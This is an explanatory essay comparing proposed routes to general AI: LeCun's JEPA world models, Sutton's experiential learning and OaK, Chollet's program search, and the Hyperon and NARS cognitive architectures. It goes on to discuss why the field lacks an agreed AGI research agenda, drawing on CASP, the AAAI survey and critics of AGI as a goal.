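Some researchers think the leading labs' systems lack something that more computation and better scoring won't supply, but they disagree about what. Yann LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world. Rich Sutton wants agents that keep learning from their own actions, and François Chollet wants systems that search for exact rules. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang would build memory, reasoning and attention as explicit parts. Each proposal comes with a design, so we can ask how well the design works and whether language models still lack what it is meant to add.

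### World models that predict abstractions

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He objects that they imitate the structure of language without grounding in the physical world and have no lasting memory. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still called them a dead end in July 2026.

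A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. A model trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame has to predict details such as how each leaf on a tree will move, which hardly matter to someone driving past. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, instead predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the next frame. The model learns what to include in this summary.

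Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small version with LeCun. It trains on recordings of camera frames and the actions taken between them, with no rewards and no description of any task. It has two parts:

- The **encoder** turns the frame at time *t* into an embedding zₜ of 192 numbers.
- The **predictor** takes recent embeddings and the action aₜ, and outputs a guess ẑₜ₊₁ at the next embedding.

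Training minimises the squared distance between the guess and the embedding of the frame that actually followed, plus a second term:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × (departure of the embeddings from a bell-shaped spread)

Without the second term, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right, but the embeddings would carry no information about the frames. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier JEPAs needed several tricks to prevent it. Maes and colleagues project the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalise any departure from a bell curve along each direction, which forces the embeddings of different frames apart. The weight λ is the only setting that needs much tuning.

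To choose actions, the system encodes a picture of the goal as an embedding, predicts the outcomes of many random action sequences, and measures how close each outcome is to the goal in the embedding space. It keeps the best sequences, generates similar ones to evaluate, and repeats the process. It then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

Maes and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks. It beat two other JEPA systems at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse than one of them at handling a cube, and worse than both at walking between two rooms, the easiest task. It has only 15 million weights, trains on one chip in a few hours, and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as the rival system that uses a large pretrained encoder. The model's prediction error rose sharply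 when an object in a recording jumped to another place, but much less when an object suddenly changed colour. This suggests that the model tracks objects' positions more closely than their appearance.

The best evidence from real robots comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for physical robot arms without training on the particular task, according to *World Models* (2026). *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels took about 4 minutes. Sixteen seconds would still be far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

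The first of three main problems in the 2026 work is planning over long periods. Prediction errors build up when the model feeds its own guesses back in, so plans work only over short periods. *FF-JEPA* (2026) adds that the usual methods need a picture of the goal, which a robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have. *H-JEPA* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of world models for longer plans. In the version that *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes, four levels predict 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps ahead. The top level plans a rough course, which gives the next level nearer targets, and so on down to individual movements. But each level may try up to 800 starting sequences and adjust them for 30 to 90 rounds, so planning again takes a lot of computation.

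The second problem is representing velocity. A photograph of a ball in the air doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that if the training target is the embedding of a single frame, no encoder can make that embedding include velocity. Representing position and motion separately fixes this and also improves planning, so the flaw is in the common training method and probably not in the whole approach.

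Finally, a summary can leave out something that turns out to matter. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn embeddings back into pictures, and it recovered the overall scene but not always the angle of the robot's gripper. Generating the full scene avoids this problem but takes much more computation. World Labs does this with *Atlas* (2026), a model that produces images, video and 3D scenes. The company says the model keeps improving with more computation.

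There would be little reason to predict embeddings, as LeCun proposes, if generative models planned physical tasks equally well with the same data and computation. His separate claim about language models would fail if one of them reached human-level ability by any means. So far JEPA's successes are mostly gains in efficiency on narrow tasks. The same is true of VL-JEPA, a model for images and language with 1.6 billion weights. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matches the best models with 2 billion weights while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. These gains may be useful in factories, but they are not yet evidence of general AI.

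### Learning from experience

A JEPA of this kind learns from recordings and then stops learning. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Rich Sutton argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that an agent should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, and keep learning for years. They wrote that human data can bring a system up to roughly what people know, but that discovering something better requires trying things out. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

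Silver and Sutton propose that AI learn from one long stream of observations, actions and rewards. The rewards should come from the world, not from a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible. For example, a fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The danger is that it could recommend a drug that lowers the heart rate without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's satisfaction adjust which measurements count, which helps if the user notices the problem in time.

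Sutton's OaK architecture, also from 2025, is a more detailed plan for such an agent. The name stands for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the charger, and stop on arrival". The agent is supposed to invent its own options in a repeating cycle:

1. It constructs a feature, a signal that something about its situation is worth noticing, such as being next to the charger.
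2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward.
3. It learns an option that does this.
4. It learns a model of the option: where it ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects.
5. It plans with these models, in jumps instead of single steps.

Planning then means comparing options by

value = reward along the way + γᵏ × value of the place where the option ends

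Here *k* is the number of steps the option takes, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. An option that takes ten steps, has an energy penalty of 1 and ends somewhere worth 20 has a value of 0.9¹⁰ × 20 − 1, or about 6.0. One that takes three steps, has a penalty of 0.5 and ends somewhere worth 8 has a value of about 5.3, so the agent chooses the ten-step option. It needs only these two calculations and doesn't have to simulate each step.

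All parts of OaK keep learning while the agent runs. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns, so weights that hold reliable knowledge can change slowly while others adapt fast. The plan requires large networks to learn continually without forgetting, and the agent to invent useful features by itself. Sutton considers both problems unsolved, although he has called catastrophic forgetting curable.

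A smaller system shows what continual learning can look like when it works. The agent in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) learns one world model over a series of tasks and plans with it. It avoids forgetting because it refits the model to everything it has seen, using running totals instead of stored examples. The simplest case is a rule of the form y = w × x, where the best fit is

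w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²)

After the observations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the two sums are 10 and 5, so w = 2. Adding the observation (1, 3) changes the sums to 13 and 6, and w rises only to 2.17. Training on the new point alone would eventually push w to 3 and make the predictions for the earlier points wrong. This method is exact only because the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. A deep network also learns its features, so no such short list of totals summarises the data it has already seen.

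Agents can also store what they learn outside their weights. In *Forage V2* (2026), agents write up what they learned from each job in documents that other agents can read, so lessons from one Claude model, Opus, can help another, Sonnet. This matters for the dispute over OaK because if frozen models with good notes kept up with continually trained ones over months of the same work, that would cast serious doubt on Sutton's main claim. Nobody has run that comparison at a useful scale, partly because no large OaK agent exists.

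The labs have adopted half of the proposal. Their reinforcement learning already uses feedback from programs and proof checkers, and the results in mathematics fit Silver and Sutton's prediction well. But the labs choose the tasks, and a model's weights normally stop changing before it is released.

### Searching for short programs

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* explains. Neural networks are good at the first, which is recognising that things are similar, as when someone sees that a blurry shape is probably a dog. The second is finding an exact rule, such as a procedure that sorts any list, and programs express such rules better than networks do. Chollet wants a system that uses both, and founded a laboratory called Ndea to build it.

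Program search starts with a few examples of a new problem and looks for a program that solves it. There are often too many candidates to try them all. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. If a network can use the examples to narrow each step to five plausible operations, only 5⁵, or 3,125, remain. When the search succeeds, the system adds useful pieces of the program to a library. A ten-step program made of two pieces from the library then takes only two steps. The network also gets better at predicting which pieces will be useful, but if it leaves out one that the solution needs, the search can't succeed.

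A program that fits all the examples can still be wrong, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out for the ARC puzzles. One common remedy is to prefer the program that gives the shortest total description:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

A grid of 100 cells in ten colours takes about 332 bits to write out cell by cell. An exact 40-bit program gives a shorter description than a 20-bit program that gets five cells wrong, because each correction takes about 10 bits to specify the cell and its colour, for a total of about 70 bits. The exact program is also shorter than a 300-bit program that just lists most of the cells and would be useless on the next grid.

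Case and Danger tested how well this approach works without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. Its evolutionary search varies promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide this search. The system produces a weighted set of possible answers, with reasoning that a person can read line by line.

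AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, equivalent to solving 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035, or less than half a cent for the whole set. The third-place entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.64%, but on private puzzles that its developers couldn't study in advance.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner. According to NVIDIA, NVARC is a neural system that trains on a large set of invented puzzles and then adapts to each new one. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private set, according to ARC Prize (2025). The difference of 7.5 points only roughly measures the gain, because the two scores may come from different puzzles. A gain is still plausible, because each puzzle allows two attempts and a rule-based system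 is likely to fail on different puzzles from a neural one.

By December 2026 these scores were far below the 91.25% achieved by that year's winner, so AlexNot is impressive for its low cost rather than its accuracy. Part of its efficiency also comes from knowledge its makers built in, which would lower its score on Chollet's own measure of intelligence. The method isn't confined to coloured grids, since a second version recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. Case and Danger present the system as a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

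Most program search now uses a language model to propose programs. An early method used GPT-4o to generate many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a later system from the company Poetiq has the model write a program, runs it, and has the model fix the errors. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that another system, which also builds up a library as Chollet proposes, scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that handled new problems just as well and as cheaply without a separate search or library would be evidence against Chollet's proposal. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, achieved without running programs, comes close to this in skill but not in cost.

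### Memory, reasoning and attention as separate parts

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, in which engineers decide what the main parts are and how they work together. Wang distinguishes three ways to build one. Researchers can develop separate abilities and then connect them, design the overall structure first and then fill in the modules, or start from a single technique and extend it. Goertzel's Hyperon is closest to the second approach, and Wang's own NARS is closest to the third.

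Hyperon keeps its knowledge in one large network of linked items, called the Atomspace. It stores facts, goals and programs there in the same form, so it can reason about its own programs and rewrite them. Several methods work on this shared memory, including probabilistic logic, evolutionary program search and neural networks. Each item has an importance score, which rises when the item is useful and is partly passed on to related items. The system focuses on the items with the highest scores. To act, it looks for procedures that it predicts will achieve its goals in the current situation.

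Goertzel expects Hyperon's parts to help each other. When logical reasoning stalls, for example, program search might supply a new hypothesis to test. This gives a fairly clear way to test whether the design's complexity is worthwhile, because the complete system should do much better than its best component alone. For now, the case for Hyperon appears to rest more on its design than on scores in broad tests, which makes the system hard to compare with a language model.

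NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) starts from the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. It takes in statements, questions and goals, and can revise any belief. Each belief has a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*, which depend on the amount of evidence *w* and the part of it that is positive, *w*⁺:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1)

If an action has worked 9 times out of 10, f is 0.90 and c is 0.91. If it then works once in two more attempts, the evidence becomes 10 out of 12, so f falls to 0.83 while c rises to 0.92. When the system has to choose, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

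e = c × (f − ½) + ½

This action has an expectation of 0.81. An action that has worked in its only trial has a perfect frequency but a confidence of 0.5, which gives it an expectation of 0.75. In this simplified case, NARS would choose the action with the longer record. Because its time is limited, NARS also prioritizes items, working more often on urgent or useful ones and forgetting those whose priority stays lowest.

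This is an attractive way to treat uncertainty, and it is easier to inspect than a language model's, but the evidence for it is modest. In 2023, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon compared a version of NARS with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and found NARS competitive on simple control tasks, especially unpredictable ones. Wang reports that critics call NARS's notion of general intelligence vague. To count as general on this view, a system only has to be able to try to solve any problem it can represent, so failing at one task is little evidence against the theory. A better test would give NARS and an ordinary learner the same experience and computing time, add more subjects, and see whether NARS falls behind. Wang himself says that designs built on one technique have difficulty being versatile and easy to extend.

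### What the labs' systems have since acquired

All four diagnoses date from before the models of autumn 2026, and each describes something those models now partly have.

| Route | What language models lack, on this view | What the leading systems now do | What remains undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | A grasp of what actions lead to, grounded in the physical world | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games and plan with them | The same in messy physical settings |
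| Experience | Lasting learning from their own actions | Train on checked attempts, and keep notes in use | Learning in the weights throughout deployment |
| Program search | Exact rules built for each new problem | Write, run and repair programs | A library that keeps growing across different fields |
| Cognitive architectures | Explicit memory, reasoning and attention | Use files, search and planning tools supplied by a harness | Consistent beliefs with reliable confidence |

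In the spring, leading models couldn't form a working model of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by September Astra was recording the games' rules in its own compact notation. ARC Prize reports that in one trial it also wrote small software libraries for particular games.

Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that the key question is how robust the ability is. He can fairly claim to have been right about the first part of his prediction, that systems would need symbolic models of the world. But Astra's notes don't show that engineers have to build a separate symbolic component, because the model invented the notation itself.

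Other systems give mixed evidence about how much structure to build in. Tycho can have a separate builder write a world model as a program, test it against what has happened, and plan with it. It scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tufa Labs' entry, which led the open competition in June, also played by writing and running Python. Its developers found that handmade tools lowered the score and that letting the model improvise worked better, ARC Prize reports. The winning entry in the 2026 paper contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, uses an intermediate amount of built-in structure. It gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets the model decide how to search that record with code, according to Faisal.

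A harness that gives a language model files, search and a code interpreter is already a simple cognitive architecture, though the model does nearly all the reasoning. The other routes are therefore less separate from the labs' own than their advocates suggest. They are also harder to judge by results, since a lab can adopt a good idea from any of them without the rest of the design. LeCun's claims about physical understanding and Sutton's about learning that continues for years are still the easiest to test, because tools and notes can't easily provide either.

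## Why there is no agreed research agenda for general AI

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Goertzel each have a research agenda for general AI, and the leading labs have much of one, but they don't all share a single agenda. An agreed agenda would include a target, the problems to solve to reach it, methods for solving them and a test of completion. By contrast, researchers in the narrow field of protein structure prediction had all four long before AlphaFold largely solved their problem.

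### What protein researchers had

The researchers were trying to predict the three-dimensional position of each amino acid in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have measured progress every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Teams submit their predictions before publication, so they cannot have trained on the answers.

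The main error measure is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They then average the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 100, the score is 83. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020.

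CASP didn't require anyone to agree on methods. Some teams simulated physical forces, some assembled fragments of known structures and others trained neural networks, and the blind test showed which worked best. General AI also has many methods, but no such test to compare them.

| Need | Protein-structure prediction | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The shape of a protein, given its sequence | Disputed: paid work, a set of mental abilities, or efficient learning |
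| Division into problems | Proteins with and without known relatives; which amino acids touch | Several lists that only partly overlap |
| Methods | Many, all compared on the same proteins | Many, seldom compared on the same tasks |
| Test of completion | A GDT of about 90 on unpublished structures | None that most researchers accept |

Soon after AGI researchers began holding conferences, Rohrer wrote in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that people sometimes asked them what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it. As a group, the researchers had to answer that they didn't yet know.

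Rohrer proposed choosing the test first. A good benchmark would give researchers a direction, and the final goal could emerge as they tried to raise their scores. It would have to cover a broad range of tasks, cost little to run and work for both primitive and advanced systems. But a benchmark can reward the wrong thing. Rohrer gives the example of a company that measures its concern for safety by counting injuries, and so could get a perfect score by doing no work. He also doubted that the whole field would ever accept a single benchmark, and suggested settling for several that many researchers found useful, which is close to what has happened since.

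### Three earlier attempts

The first program with "general" in its name was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it couldn't take that action yet, making the action possible became a new goal. For example, someone who has to get a child to nursery school needs to reduce the distance between the child and the school. Driving would do that, but the car's battery is dead, so the new goal is to get a working one.

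By the end of the 1960s, the program could handle 11 kinds of problem, including logic puzzles and calculus. But people had to translate each problem into objects, actions and a table showing which actions reduce which differences, and this was often the hard part. The program also failed to find solutions when there were too many possible steps. Later planning software used its method, but the program never became a general solver of problems outside such well-defined puzzles.

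In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, set a different kind of target. He argued that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay, and he wanted to measure progress by the share of jobs machines could do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his plan, which was to build one system that people could teach, rather than a special system for each job. That system would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities.

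Nilsson's proposal supplied a target and, in principle, a test, but did not specify which abilities to build in or how to teach the rest. The target has lasted better than the plan for reaching it, since the definition in OpenAI's charter is very similar.

Adams and colleagues tried to fill the gap between the starting point and the target. Their roadmap came out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009, where they found that they had "neither a well-defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result". They settled on child development as a map. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from a baby's first grasping movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them. On this map they placed seven scenarios, although the text describes only the first six in detail:

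- learning unfamiliar video games through the same screen and controls that people use
- attending a preschool, as a robot or a virtual child
- working through the school reading curriculum and passing its tests
- retelling a story as a film, or a film in words
- joining a real high school class as a virtual student
- entering an unfamiliar house and making coffee
- doing paid work, as in Nilsson's test, at the far corner of the map.

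Adams and colleagues deliberately set no order of work in their roadmap. Some researchers wanted to begin with perception and movement, others with language and logic, and any fixed order would have favoured one camp. This made the roadmap easier to accept but less useful, because a laboratory could not use it to decide what to work on next. They did offer a rough measure of progress, based on 14 areas of competence such as memory, planning and social interaction. They would count a system that did well in half of these areas, across several scenarios, as very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90% as close to general AI.

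They also adopted, with slight changes, John Laird and Robert Wray's 12 requirements for a general system, and repeated the pair's warning that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already does. This is a deeper obstacle than the lack of a task list. Protein researchers could improve one part of their method and keep the gain, but someone who solves planning in one design and memory in another may be unable to combine the two.

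Adams and colleagues asked others to help add detailed tasks and measures to their map, but the most successful systems did not follow it. The order in which children develop abilities has turned out to be a poor guide to what is easy for machines. Language models could pass high school exams before any robot could cope with a preschool, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is still harder for machines than much of university mathematics.

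The video game scenario remains the most relevant. It called for games that the system's developers had never seen, rules that the system had to discover by experiment, and a score that included how long learning took. ARC-AGI-3 is similar in all three respects, although its games are far simpler than *Half-Life* and *Tomb Raider*, which the 2012 paper mentions.

### What the researchers wanted and expected

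The people trying to build AGI wanted it for different reasons. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries, about half of them in private companies. More than half of the projects had stated humanitarian goals. The next most common aim was to advance knowledge, and others included merging with or moving beyond the human species (transhumanism), protecting ecosystems and improving animal welfare. Few companies named profit as a goal, though Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected it often was one.

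People with different motives can still share a research agenda. Some protein researchers wanted new drugs and others were curious, but both could enter CASP. Technical differences between the AGI projects were a bigger obstacle than differences in motive. Of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI mostly trained neural networks, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project set out to simulate brains. Smaller projects included Wang's NARS, Hutter's AIXI and Cyc, which stores common-sense facts in a form suited to logic and would have gained little from a better simulation of a neuron. The survey probably overstates how scattered the best-funded work is now, since the leading labs have converged on similar methods.

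Many researchers doubted those methods. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of the field, together with a survey of its community. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

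The wording can be read in different ways. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes scaling as adding computing power and data to current models. Someone who reads it that way could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the labs to build AGI, because the labs also keep changing how they train models. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what AGI is. The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, since respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies.

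The survey is best read as a record of opinion before the results of 2026. Another of its findings shows how hard such opinions are to check. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, using a neural network to find the proof and a symbolic program to check it, but it is unclear whether that system was more or less than half symbolic.

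TechSpot reports that 77% of the same researchers prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Some critics think the field should stop looking for an agenda for AGI and choose other goals. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to agree on a goal because they use the same term, and so never discuss what the goal should be. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that many AI practitioners see intelligence very differently from the scientists who study it in people and animals, while companies and governments make large decisions based on what they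 think AGI will mean.

A related trap, "generality debt", is putting off hard decisions by promising that a system will be general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning. Four of these are doing many tasks already, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and accepting many kinds of input. Two others, a general language for stating problems and a general way of representing them internally, go back to work on the General Problem Solver. Improving one kind of generality does not necessarily improve the others, so making a system "more general" is not yet a specific research goal.

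Vague goals also make for bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards them. Incentives or luck can decide which goals a field adopts, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a "goal lottery". Their last two traps are treating the choice of goals as purely technical when it depends on values, and excluding affected communities and other disciplines from that choice. They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one grand one, and spreading computing power more evenly among them.

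Much of the paper's evidence concerns AI research in general. Researchers in image recognition also overclaimed and chased benchmark records, without mentioning AGI, so the paper supports the claim that these problems exist better than the claim that AGI makes them much worse. Chasing records can also be worthwhile. CASP teams did it for decades, and it worked because the test was blind and measured what biologists wanted to know.

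The argument for variety is stronger. Most of the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. If researchers had agreed on an agenda for general AI in 1985, they would probably have chosen the wrong one. Agreeing on a test would have been less risky than agreeing on a method, because an unpopular approach could still have outperformed the others on the test.

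Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better account of AGI might avoid the traps, but they still reject AGI as a goal, partly because the words "general" and "intelligence" invite hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better reason for doing research than AGI, but it is at least as hard to turn into a list of research problems.

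Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI should not be treated as an event. They compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project's success was unmistakable and changed the world at once, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. New technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. A company announcing that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to do anything in particular. A government could not sensibly run a "Manhattan Project for AGI", because it could not tell when to stop or how much more to spend.

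Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test. Those based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on benchmarks and badly elsewhere. Those based on effects, such as outperforming people at most paid work, describe the world as much as the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only once its effects were clear.

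The medical example proves less than they suggest. Human researchers also need permission to experiment on patients, so a tester could give a person and an AI the same committee, rules and human staff, and compare the results. Such a trial would be slow and expensive but not meaningless. However, their prediction that people would not recognize AGI when they saw it has held up well. They made it after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, when some commentators already saw AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. The release of GPT-6 Astra restarted the argument.

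### A direction without a destination

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, argues, in response to complaints about vagueness, that a vague goal can still give a clear direction. He adds that disputes about exactly what the goal is should grow as one gets close to it.

Geometry supports his view. If two towns are 100 kilometres apart, a traveller 2,000 kilometres from both sees them only about 3 degrees apart and can set off without choosing between them. At 100 kilometres from both, the angle is 60 degrees, and the traveller has to choose. In 2019, a model that could hold a conversation, write a program and solve a school mathematics problem would have been progress under almost any definition of AGI. In late 2026, different definitions lead to different work. A laboratory that wants to automate paid work might spend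 its next billion dollars on reliability or robots, while one that follows Chollet would spend it on learning from less experience. On this view, the loud arguments of 2026 are a sign of progress.

But the analogy assumes that people far from the goal can see which way to go, and they have sometimes been wrong. Many early researchers thought that a program able to play master-level chess would reveal a great deal about general intelligence. Deep Blue surpassed that level, but its methods led to almost nothing outside chess. Growing disputes also don't prove that the field is close to general AI, because people also argue more when more money depends on the answer.

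### One definition and the list that follows from it

A researcher who accepts one definition of general AI can set out much more than a general direction for research. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used a definition that Khoja had helped to write, based on the ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and looked at where GPT-5 lost points. They then sorted the missing abilities by the size of advance each would need, from ordinary research and engineering, through a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, to a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pretrained networks behind today's language models.

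| Weakness | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test, and people 88.9% | Ordinary research |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at spotting impossible videos | Probably ordinary research |
| Spatial memory | 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but below the human average | Ordinary research |
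| Made-up facts | GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of hard factual questions | Ordinary research, since Claude models did much better |
| Storing new knowledge | Zero points | A standard breakthrough |

Dividing the problem this way can show where a weakness comes from. Leading models did worse than most people on an IQ test that involves completing visual patterns. When testers described the same patterns in words, the top models' scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded most people's. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them, so a developer should work on vision.

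Nothing on the list needed a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models.

This comes close to a real agenda, with a target, a division into problems, an estimate of their difficulty and an end point. The methods are the least developed part. For intuitive physics, Khoja and Hiscott mostly rely on general progress to improve everything at once, whereas LeCun thinks intuitive physics requires a different kind of model. Khoja and Hiscott also treat the gaps as largely separate. If Laird and Wray were right, closing the last one could reopen others, as when training a model on new material makes it forget old skills.

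*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a different list of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Only continual learning clearly matches an item on Khoja and Hiscott's list, although reliability partly overlaps with made-up facts. The article also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, but after the ARC-AGI-3 results this is no longer defensible for generalization.

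People who define AGI by the same ten abilities can agree on what AI lacks and still disagree about how hard it will be to develop. *Continual Learning* cites the score of zero for storing new knowledge and concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott think one breakthrough could close this gap within a few years.

### Building first and explaining later

The lack of an agreed research agenda may not matter much, because engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. AI labs likewise train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do.

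The history of steam supports their approach only up to a point. Engine builders lacked a theory, but they knew exactly what they wanted. Mine owners in Cornwall compared engines by how much water each could lift for a bushel of coal, and from 1811 a monthly report published the figures. An engineer with a new design could show that it was better without persuading anyone of a theory. AI researchers can do the same for a proof or a program, because a computer can check the result, but they have no equivalent test for judgement or general ability.

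The claim that general AI has "no clear research agenda" is false if it means that nobody has one. Khoja and Hiscott have a list, ARC Prize has a series of tests, and OpenAI has a date for its automated researcher. The claim is also false if it means that research can't advance without an agreed plan, since the results of 2026 show that it can. Disagreement about methods is not the real difficulty either, because protein researchers also disagreed a lot about methods.

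Researchers have not agreed on a target for general AI or on a test of whether it has been reached. When AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 in CASP, rival teams accepted the result because they had accepted the test before they knew who would win. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not settle whether it was AGI, because researchers had never agreed that passing the test would amount to AGI.
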